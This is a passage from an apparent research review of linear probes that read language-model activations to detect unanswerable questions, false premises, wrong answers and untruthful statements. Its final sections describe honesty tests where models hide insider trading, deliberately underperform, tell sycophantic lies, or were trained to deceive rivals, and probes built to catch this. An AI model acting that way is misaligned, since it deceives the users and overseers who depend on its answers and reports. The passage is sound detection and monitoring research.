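1. They computed a candidate direction $v_{\ell,p}$ for each layer $\ell$ and each token position $p$ between the end of the prompt and the start of the reply. Each candidate is a difference of means between unanswerable and answerable questions.
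2. They added each candidate to the model's activations at its own layer and position, and measured how strongly this pushed the model towards the word "unanswerable". If $p_i$ is the probability of the word's first token on validation question $i$, the steering score over $K$ questions is
$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$
3. They kept the candidate with the highest steering score.
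4. They scored each new question by projecting its activation onto that direction, and flagged it if the score passed a threshold chosen on validation data.

The second step favours directions that affect the model's output over directions that merely separate the two classes. However, it selects only the layer and token position to read from. The data fully determine the candidate direction at each layer and position, so the selection can't remove a dataset's incidental patterns from that direction. In Llama, the step selected the last token at layer 16 of 32 for every dataset. The resistance to overfitting probably comes from the difference of means, which has no weights to optimise. Liu and colleagues likewise found that difference-of-means probes did slightly better than logistic ones on unseen tasks.

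Lavi and colleagues repeated the procedure on four reading-comprehension datasets: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, and modified versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue. RepLiQA's documents are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For the modified versions, Slobodkin and colleagues had made questions unanswerable by swapping in similar paragraphs without the answer. Each dataset supplied 1,200 examples for computing directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

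A direction detected about 83% of the unanswerable questions in the dataset it was derived from, and a logistic classifier trained on activations detected about 87%. On unseen datasets, the direction's recall fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points and the classifier's by 30.2.

This comparison makes the direction look better than it is, because recall doesn't count false alarms. In Llama, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 flagged 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but it correctly identified only 16% of the answerable ones. A fairer measure is macro-average F1, the mean of the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable questions. The table averages the published scores over the twelve pairs of different datasets.

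| Method and model | Same dataset | Unseen dataset, original threshold | Unseen dataset, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, Llama | 83.7 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| Classifier, Llama | 86.5 | 65.9 | not tested |
| Direction, Gemma | 82.4 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Classifier, Gemma | 87.8 | 68.6 | not tested |

With the original thresholds, the direction scores only three or four points higher than the classifier on unseen datasets. The much better scores in the last column come from changing the threshold.

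### One direction, several thresholds

Lavi and colleagues kept each direction unchanged but chose a new threshold on the new dataset's validation set. The SQuAD 2.0 direction then correctly classified 77% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions and 77% of its answerable ones. For the MuSiQue direction, the new threshold raised the share of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions detected from 19% to 78%. The directions had already ranked the questions reasonably well, but all the scores in one dataset were higher than those in the other.

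This can happen because the average activation differs between datasets, perhaps because their passages differ in length or style. If part of that difference lies along the direction, it shifts every score in a dataset by the same amount.

For example, suppose a direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions by two standard deviations in each of two datasets, but scores in the second dataset are all two standard deviations higher. A threshold chosen separately for each dataset classifies 84% of its questions correctly. Applied to the second dataset, the first dataset's threshold would correctly classify nearly every unanswerable question but only 16% of the answerable ones. The best single threshold for an equal mixture of the two datasets classifies 74% correctly.

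A shared direction doesn't guarantee a single working detector, because a deployed detector receives questions from many sources and needs a threshold before anyone has labelled examples from all of them. Lavi and colleagues used 800 labelled examples for each new dataset.

The comparison with the classifier is also uneven, because the classifier kept its old threshold. The direction leads by 16 points in Llama and 11 in Gemma with its new thresholds. Kamiński and colleagues provide a better comparison because they report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They trained logistic probes on six newer models, and probes trained on either SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue and tested on the other scored between 0.77 and 0.90. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48 on MuSiQue, so differences in wording don't explain the result there. Logistic probes evidently also learn a ranking that carries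 over between datasets, and much of the classifier's failure in Lavi and colleagues' tests may have come from its threshold.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, avoided needing labels by setting the threshold at the new dataset's median score. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction's average accuracy fell from 82.5% on its own dataset to 80.2% on other datasets, a loss of 2.3 points. They also trained two systems more flexible than the direction to make the same judgement: a small network that edits the model's activations and a set of adjustments to the model's weights. Their accuracy fell by 16.4 and 22.2 points respectively. This supports the idea that more flexible methods learn more of a dataset's incidental features.

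The median works as a threshold only because exactly half the questions in these datasets are unanswerable. If 10% were unanswerable, the median would still flag half of all questions, including at least 44% of the answerable ones.

A new threshold can't repair a poor ranking either. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a logistic probe, one using unanswerable questions with their original passages and the other using the same questions with the passages left blank. They then calibrated both on the same labelled examples. On new SQuAD 2.0 articles with passages included, training with blank passages lowered the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.923 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.934 to 0.904 in Gemma-2-9B.

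Both parts of this result support the shared-direction view. Less suitable training data made the probe worse, as the view predicts. But the probe trained on blank passages still did well on a test where every question had a passage, so it can't have learned only to detect missing text. Unless the wording of the questions revealed the labels, missing and unhelpful passages must affect the activations in similar ways.

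### Beyond questions about a passage

The evidence so far comes from different datasets for one condition. Without computing new directions, Lavi and colleagues also tested their existing ones on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no determinate answer, and on the false premises in CREPE. The F1 scores below are for the original threshold and then for a new one.

| Source of the direction | SelfAware | CREPE |
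|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 → 74.5 | 46.0 → 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 → 78.7 | 36.9 → 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 → 74.3 | 42.7 → 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 → 71.3 | 35.6 → 59.1 |

How these scores compare with guessing depends on the class balance and the type of F1, which Lavi and colleagues don't state. They probably used macro-average F1, as they did for their other transfer results. With macro-average F1 and balanced classes, flipping a coin would score 50 and giving every question the same label would score 33, so the CREPE results would be about ten points better than a coin flip. If the scores are instead F1 for the unanswerable class alone, flagging every question as unanswerable would score 67 on balanced classes, higher than every CREPE result.

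On the more favourable reading, we can roughly convert the results to AUROC if we assume that the scores in both classes are Gaussian with the same spread and that the two kinds of error are equally common. The SelfAware results then correspond to AUROCs of about 0.79 to 0.87, and the CREPE results to about 0.63 to 0.67. The direction for unanswerable reading-comprehension questions therefore detects questions with no determinate answer fairly well, but detects false premises only weakly.

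With the original thresholds, the CREPE scores are close to those of a detector that puts nearly every question in the same class. This may be because the directions partly depend on whether the prompt contains a passage with the answer. Neither SelfAware nor CREPE supplies passages, so every question would look unanswerable.

Some questions in SQuAD 2.0 have premises that the passage contradicts, but these questions explain little of the transfer to CREPE. The directions from Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose unanswerable questions were made by swapping paragraphs instead, score within three points of SQuAD 2.0's direction on CREPE.

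How much sharing the CREPE result implies depends on the AUROC a dedicated probe would reach, but Lavi and colleagues did not train one. In the geometric model, a transfer AUROC of 0.65 would imply a cosine of about 0.7 if a dedicated probe had an AUROC of 0.70, but only about 0.2 if it had an AUROC of 0.95.

SelfAware has a different weakness. Its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and Kamiński and colleagues separated them with an AUROC of 0.94 using word counts alone. Lavi and colleagues' reading-comprehension directions were not learned from SelfAware's wording, but they may still respond to the difference between a plain factual question and a philosophical one. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, probes trained on SelfAware still reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. The activations therefore contain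 other information that separates the two kinds of question, but this doesn't show that Lavi and colleagues' directions use it.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied a different kind of unanswerable question, in which the problem breaks a formal rule. An example is computing the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In each of 11 models, they computed one direction for mathematics and another for code, and these separated possible from impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.94. Without retraining, such directions scored between 0.59 and 0.90 on FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises. Du and Hu warn against merging these conditions into one category and argue that their directions do not represent unanswerability in general. The score of 0.90 nevertheless suggests substantial overlap in at least some cases.

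The transfer also depends on what the probe learns from. In the earlier study *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, Du (2026) measured how far each activation lay from the average for answerable prompts, using no unanswerable examples. This distance detected unanswerable mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 but gave no reliable signal for factual prompts. Lavi and colleagues' success on factual passages suggests that the signal exists there but is hidden by larger differences between prompts unless the probe has labels to learn from.

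Kamiński and colleagues trained a probe on two kinds of unanswerable question and tested it on a third, leaving out each kind in turn. The three kinds were mathematics problems with missing information, questions whose passage lacks the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. In Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC on the held-out kind was 0.94 for passages, 0.85 for questions nobody can answer, and 0.80 for mathematics. In Granite 4.1 8B, the figures were 0.90, 0.77 and 0.67. These are upper bounds, because the researchers used the held-out data to pick the best layer, but they are well above chance.

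The thresholds again did not transfer between datasets. Kamiński and colleagues examined two models for this, and in both, a probe with a fixed threshold flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems, answerable or not, and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within most datasets, the probe still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance. There is therefore good evidence of a partly shared direction for unanswerability, but little evidence that one fixed threshold works across datasets. None of these experiments applied an unanswerability direction to a model's own false answers.

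## The case for separate directions

Researchers who argue for separate directions think probes fail to transfer because a model has no single signal even for a wrong answer. It may have one signal for a misremembered fact and another for an arithmetic error. If one condition has several signals, there is little reason to expect unanswerable questions, false premises and false answers to share a direction.

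On this view, more varied training should help little with an unfamiliar task, and a probe will need labelled examples from every task it has to cover.

### One condition in seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues make the fullest version of the argument. They collected answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to questions from seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general factual questions. TriviaQA and the original SQuAD also cover general topics but supply a passage. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K harder ones.

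A language model judged whether each answer was right, and the researchers trained a logistic probe on each dataset. They read activations at the token that ends the answer and at the one before it, in the last layer and at three quarters of the model's depth. The results below are for the final token and last layer of Qwen, and the other combinations gave similar ones.

When every probe was tested on every dataset, the probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on each other's questions. Performance dropped substantially for most other pairs of datasets, and the biology and mathematics datasets were isolated from the rest.

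The cosines between the probes' weights followed a similar pattern. Most were below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the low values near-orthogonal, which overstates the separation. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and even in 100 dimensions, two random directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.2. Across all pairs, the cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on another dataset.

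They also trained sparse probes, which penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares. This pushes most weights to exactly zero. The sparse probes performed as well as the ordinary ones, though each used only a small part of the activation's 3,584 numbers. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of the numbers they used, but for most pairs of datasets the overlap was less than 15%.

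Low overlap between two sparse probes is weaker evidence for separate directions than it looks, because the probes could use different numbers in the activation to detect the same signal. When several numbers carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences in the data can decide which one it keeps. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two sparse probes trained on separate samples of the same dataset.

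Finally, the researchers plotted the activations in two dimensions with a method that keeps similar activations close together. Most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters. That distance could make a threshold fail on a new task even if the direction were the same in every cluster, as with the unanswerability thresholds in the previous section.

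### Training on several tasks at once

Azizian and colleagues then tested whether training on a mixture of tasks would solve the problem. For each of the seven datasets, a probe trained on the other six performed substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset.

A second test gave the probe more help. They required its weights to be a weighted sum of the six other probes,

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i \theta_i$$

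but chose the coefficients $\alpha_i$ using labelled examples from the target dataset. If the target's direction were a blend of the other six, this probe would match the dedicated one. It did not, which the researchers take as direct evidence that the directions are orthogonal.

The result shows that each task's direction is partly distinct, but not that the directions share nothing. In the geometric model from the earlier sections, with $\delta = 3$, the best blend of six other directions has an AUROC of 0.50 if the cosines between directions are 0, 0.84 if they are 0.3, and 0.92 if they are 0.5. The blend falls short of the dedicated probe's 0.98 in all three cases, so the degree of sharing has to be judged by how far the blend's AUROC rises above 0.5.

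A third test checked whether linear probes are too simple. The researchers built a mixture of 16 small neural networks, called experts, with a gate that learned which experts to use for each input. They trained it on six datasets and tested it on the seventh. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six, even when they tuned its settings on the test task. Extra flexibility evidently doesn't help when the training data lack the relevant examples.

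The probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the dedicated probes, and its weights were close to the sum of theirs. Performance drops when the target task is missing from the training data.

### Thresholds for an unfamiliar task

Even if a probe is inaccurate on a new task, it might be possible to limit how often it accepts wrong answers as correct. Azizian and colleagues tried to do this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples. To accept at most 30% of wrong answers, for example, the threshold is a score that no more than 30% of the known wrong answers exceed. The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the labelled ones, and on a new task they may not. A stricter variant, designed for several tasks, also allows for differences between them.

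The researchers trained and calibrated on six datasets and tested on the seventh, with a target of 30%.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task method met it much more reliably, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.09. But it also reduced recall to 0.24, so it rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

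Part of this shortfall arises because the threshold was stricter than the target required. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, relaxing the threshold until the probe accepted 30% of wrong answers would raise the share of correct answers accepted to about 54%. The rest arises because the probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones too unreliably. Under the same assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 could accept 68% of correct answers while accepting only 9% of wrong ones. But the strict probe still accepted correct answers more than twice as often as wrong ones, so some of what it learned from the other tasks had carried over.

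### The same pattern in other models

*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) extended the comparison to nine models and 16 datasets on subjects including science, common sense and programming. Cohen et al. trained logistic probes on a model's activations before it answered, to predict whether the answer would be right. They call the resulting weights uncertainty vectors, although the labels record whether each answer was right.

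In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the vectors at layer 22 were close to orthogonal, except for one trained on all the datasets together. Most vectors that worked on their own dataset were close to chance on others. But in Qwen2.5-7B, vectors trained on three sets of mathematical word problems worked on each other's datasets, and Cohen and colleagues found similar transfer among factual datasets. The vectors therefore seem to differ more by kind of task than by individual dataset.

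These probes were weak to begin with. With the best layer for each dataset, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 58% on GSM8K to 76% on two factual datasets, and averaged 69%. A fall to chance from these levels is less striking than a fall from 95% would be. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which may account for some of the failures.

Training may affect the separation too. Cohen and colleagues found better transfer in instruction-tuned models and in a version of Mistral-7B trained to use a special "I don't know" token. But Azizian and colleagues still found the separation in instruction-tuned models.

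Both studies used logistic probes, which can pick up incidental patterns. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) instead used differences of means, computed from at most 50 questions per task. It compared directions from ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA in five models. No cosine similarity between directions exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

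They used the directions to choose between multiple-choice answers, and compared the results with choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. In three small models, the ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 percentage points, while TruthfulQA's own direction improved it by 38 to 45 points. The ARC direction transferred a little, but it missed most of what distinguished correct answers in TruthfulQA.

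*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a general correctness direction exists. It separates whether an answer is right from whether the model later judges it to be right. On answers where the two differed, the direction for actual correctness often reversed between mathematics and questions about movies, while the direction for the model's judgement transferred. A probe that transfers between tasks may therefore be detecting the model's judgement of its answer.

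### Features for uncertainty and features for error

The studies so far compare whole directions. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that breaks an activation into smaller parts. It converts the activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can remove from the activation to see what changes.

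Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to separate being unsure from being wrong in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured how evenly each model spread probability over the four options. They counted a model as confident on the quarter of questions where its probabilities were most concentrated, and as uncertain on the quarter where they were most even.

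They then looked for uncertainty features, which were more active in uncertain correct answers than in confident correct ones, and incorrectness features, which were more active in confident wrong answers than in confident correct ones. Some features met both criteria.

| Feature group | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | The most damaging single feature cut accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
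| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | Accuracy changed by 0.03 points or less on average |
| Both | 102 | 934 | Suppressing a selected set raised accuracy by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. If so, a detector for a model's uncertainty would not necessarily detect its confident mistakes. In Llama, suppressing the selected features from the third group also lowered the entropy of the answers by 75%, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Suppressing random features had almost no effect.

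The contrast between the groups depends partly on how the researchers chose the features. The gain in the third group came from features already screened for not harming accuracy. When the researchers applied the same screen to Llama's uncertainty features and suppressed those that passed together, accuracy barely changed and entropy fell, so the first and third groups looked more alike.

The incorrectness group is also fragile. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median instead of using the outer quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in the group, and most of the rest joined the group that passed both tests. The researchers did not correct for the large number of features they tested. With a two-sided test at the 5% level that keeps only positive differences, about 250 of every 10,000 unrelated features would pass by chance, which is close to the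 255 found in Llama. Features that passed by chance would also have no effect when suppressed.

The same study provides the best evidence for a shared signal. Three features that tracked both uncertainty and incorrectness, all in one layer of Llama, predicted whether the model's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.79. Features that tracked only incorrectness stayed near chance.

### Answerability from one form to another

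Answerability shows a similar mixture of success and failure. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions in Gemma 2 and also searched for single sparse-autoencoder features that detected unanswerable questions. They tested both on four other datasets:

- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD
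- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations that sometimes contain an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a named person, who is either a well-known actor or invented

On SQuAD 2.0, the linear probe was about 90% accurate and the best features about 80%. At layer 31, the probe and several features also did well on the equations, and a few features matched the probe on IDK. But the features did badly on BoolQ, and the probe did badly on the questions about people. Combining up to five features improved the results on SQuAD 2.0 but not on the other datasets.

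When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy in every one, so the failures on the other datasets were not due to a missing signal. At layer 20, however, the good features for BoolQ, the equations and the people were different from the ones they had found with SQuAD 2.0, as we would expect if the directions are separate.

Two other explanations are possible. Sparse autoencoders sometimes split one broad concept into several narrow features, which Heindrich and colleagues suggest may have happened here. The datasets also use different senses of answerability. Whether the model can answer the question about a person's age depends on what it learned about that person in training, while a SQuAD 2.0 question is answerable if the passage contains the answer, so there is no obvious reason for a probe trained on one to detect the other.

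Du, whose study was described in the previous section, controlled the wording more tightly by changing one element in each question. For instance, "the next prime number after 29" became "the next prime number after the largest prime number". Distance from the average answerable prompt separated the two versions better for some kinds of prompt than for others.

| Kind of prompt | Matched pairs | AUROC in three models |
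|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Python code | 30 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Facts | 10 | 0.66 to 0.71 |

The difference for factual prompts was not statistically significant in any model, and Du concludes that the signal depends on the form of the prompt. In Du's account, an undefined quantity breaks the structure of a mathematics problem, whereas a question about the currency of Atlantis looks like any other factual question.

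Ten pairs are too few to establish that the factual signal is absent. Du points out that ten pairs were enough to reveal the effect in mathematics, but that effect was larger. The estimated differences for facts were 0.44 to 0.76 standard deviations. With ten pairs, a real difference of 0.6 standard deviations would reach significance only about a third of the time. An AUROC near 0.7 is compatible with either no signal or a moderate one.

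The mathematics result has another explanation. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematics prompts were closer to the average factual prompt than to the average mathematics prompt. Phrases such as "the last Fibonacci number" are unusual in mathematics, so the distance may partly measure odd wording. Distance also doesn't measure direction. Unanswerable mathematics and code prompts could both be far from normal but on opposite sides of it, so similar scores wouldn't show that they share a direction.

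### What low cosines can establish

Low cosines and failed transfer are the two kinds of evidence for separate directions. Low cosines are the weaker evidence, because errors in estimating a direction push its cosine with other directions towards zero.

Suppose that two probes trained on independent samples of dataset A have an average cosine of $r_A$, and that the corresponding figure for dataset B is $r_B$. If the true directions have a cosine of $\rho$ and the estimation errors are unrelated, a probe from A and a probe from B will have a cosine of about

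$$\rho\sqrt{r_A r_B}$$

If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are both 0.4, two identical directions will appear to have a cosine of 0.4. The probes could still work well. With $\delta = 3$ and isotropic noise, each would have an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the true direction. Averaging the cosines over several runs, as Azizian and colleagues did, makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

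Researchers can check for estimation error by comparing probes trained on different samples of the same dataset. Heindrich and colleagues found that such probes were very similar for SQuAD 2.0, so estimation error was small there. But it probably affected one of the comparisons by Armstrong and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between the ARC and biology directions was below 0.16, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology questions by 20 points. The biology direction, which was estimated from far fewer examples, gave no improvement. The cosine may therefore be low only because the biology direction was poorly estimated.

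Cosines also depend on the scale of the numbers in the activation. Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number in every activation by ten, the probes need weights of (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) to give the same scores, and their cosine becomes −0.98. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that comparing a probe's weights with a difference of means is meaningful only with a fixed way of measuring angles. Plain cosines can also predict transfer poorly. In one condition that Ying and colleagues tested, they accounted for as little as 1% of the variation in transfer.

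Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give the most direct counterexample in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. One version of the prompt contained only the statement, and another first asked whether it was correct. The statements and labels were the same, but the two probes were almost orthogonal. The results were consistent when they changed the final punctuation mark so that both versions ended in the same token.

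Nearly orthogonal probes can therefore come from the same condition in the same model. The datasets used by Azizian and colleagues differ in format as well as subject, and only some include a passage, so the low cosines could partly reflect the format. But this doesn't make a universal detector more feasible, since a probe that depends on the wording of the prompt would also be unreliable in use. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer to the second version of the prompt often dropped sharply, although for the simplest statements this happened only in certain layers.

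### What failed transfer can establish

Failed transfer is harder to attribute to noise. If two probes were noisy estimates of the same direction, each would be about as accurate on the other's dataset as on its own, but many of the probes in these studies were much less accurate on the other dataset.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that exactly two cities in a list of two were in a given country. It had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements that required counting cities in a list of five, while a dedicated probe scored 0.82. By the ratio introduced earlier, these scores imply a cosine of only about 0.2 between the two probes' directions, even though both tasks use the same kind of geographical knowledge.

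In the same study, however, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of simple statements about cities, so mathematics and facts are not always separate. Azizian and colleagues found that mathematics was isolated, but they used models' own answers to word problems, while Poulis and colleagues used finished statements. The kind of reasoning, and whether the probe is judging a model's own answer or a finished statement, may matter more than whether the subject is mathematics.

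Some failures are reversals, like the earlier ones for negated statements. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers. The AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.47 across models, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of only 0.08. With isotropic noise, a cosine of −0.08 would give an AUROC of about 0.43, so the lowest scores suggest that the directions are more opposed than the cosine indicates. Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is present but points in a different direction. They restored much of the transfer to other datasets by training on several datasets at once.

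Azizian, Cohen and Armstrong and their colleagues kept the condition fixed and changed the task, so their results don't directly show whether different conditions have separate directions. A probe for unanswerable questions, false premises and false answers has to work across conditions, which may vary within a single task. In trivia, for example, unanswerable questions and wrong answers could shift the activations in the same direction, while in mathematics both could shift them in another. A probe trained on unanswerable trivia questions would then detect wrong answers to trivia questions but miss unanswerable mathematics problems. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare the conditions on the same kind of question, in the same model and at the same token.

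## The case for general and specific directions side by side

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues argue that a model can have both general and specific directions, which the two previous views treat as alternatives. On their account, some directions separate true from false in every domain, some in a few related domains, and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these, so it may transfer badly to other domains even though a general direction exists.

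The geometric model from the earlier sections can express this idea. Suppose the shift for domain $k$ has a general part along $g$, which is the same in every domain, and a specific part along $s_k$, which is at right angles to $g$ and to the specific parts of all other domains:

$$\Delta_k = \delta\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, g + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, s_k\right)$$

The shift still has length $\delta$, and any two domains still have a cosine of $\rho$. The table gives AUROCs for $\delta = 3$.

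| Cosine $\rho$ | Probe trained on one domain, tested on another | General direction $g$, any domain | Specific direction $s_k$, own domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Neither a general direction nor a domain-specific one can be ruled out by how well a probe transfers between domains. In the first row, a probe trained on one domain barely beats chance on another, yet a general direction with an AUROC of 0.75 exists. In the last row, transfer is nearly perfect, but each domain still has a specific direction that works only in that domain.

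The hypothesis can also be true in a fairly trivial way, because we can split any set of shifts with equal positive cosines into general and specific parts like this, whether or not the model uses those parts separately. We need interventions to test whether it does.

### Earlier evidence for more than one direction

The idea that truth takes up more than one direction is older than this hypothesis. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. The best probe correctly classified 83.3% of held-out answers. They then trained a second probe, constrained to be orthogonal to the first. It still beat chance, and they concluded that truth lies in a subspace.

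However, a second, orthogonal probe can succeed even when there is only one shift. In the two-number example from the first section, the condition moves activations along (1, 0) and logistic regression finds (1, −1). The direction (1, 1) is orthogonal to that probe, but cases with the condition still score higher along it on average, so both probes detect the same shift.

*Truth is Universal* makes a more specific claim. The earlier discussion of negation introduced its general direction and its polarity direction. In full, *Truth is Universal* approximates the activation for a statement about topic $i$ as

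$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler estimated the two directions by least squares on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. Along $t_G$, true and false statements separated with AUROCs close to 1 whether or not they were negated. Along $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no important third direction.

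After the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Some topic-specific information therefore remained. This result is close to what Ying and colleagues later proposed.

How general the truth signal looks also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had studied in a similar model, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing.

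### Truth, flattery and inverted expectations

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of domains, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They began with five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as the statement that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novel
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

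The first four kinds had about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements and their false versions, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. The ethical set contained 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.

They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to please the user. They recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then repeated each question with an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular option. They kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. Each case had a control with the same question and biography, except that the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement.

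The third group was the inverted set, in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements count as lies. The last group consisted of three existing honesty tests, in which a model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms, or lies while playing a role.

The researchers trained logistic probes on layer 33 activations, averaged over the tokens of each reply. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four and on some of the honesty tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and inverted lies. The researchers had chosen the layer and type of probe by how well probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, which slightly favours the results for that transfer.

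The probe trained on the inverted set scored only about 0.28 on ordinary statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates simply how such reversals arise. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn either one. In versions of Gemma-2-9B rewarded in training for deceiving rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many training examples.

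The inverted set is similarly ambiguous, because every true statement in it also violates the user's instruction. A probe that learned to detect only literal truth would score close to 0 on ordinary statements, where the false statements are the lies. A probe that learned to detect violations could score close to 1, since a false reply to a request for a fact is also a violation. A score of 0.28 suggests that the probe detects a mixture of the two, with more weight on literal truth.

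Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the domains together, and it performed well on every one, including both kinds of lying on which the other probes had failed. To do well on the inverted set too, the joint probe has to give false statements higher scores under the ordinary prompt and true statements higher scores under the inverted one. No linear probe could do this if falsity shifted the activations in the same way under both prompts, so the instruction must change how the model represents true and false statements.

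### Comparing directions where the data vary

Ying and colleagues explained the pattern of transfer by comparing the probes' directions. They used the Mahalanobis cosine introduced earlier, which weights the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

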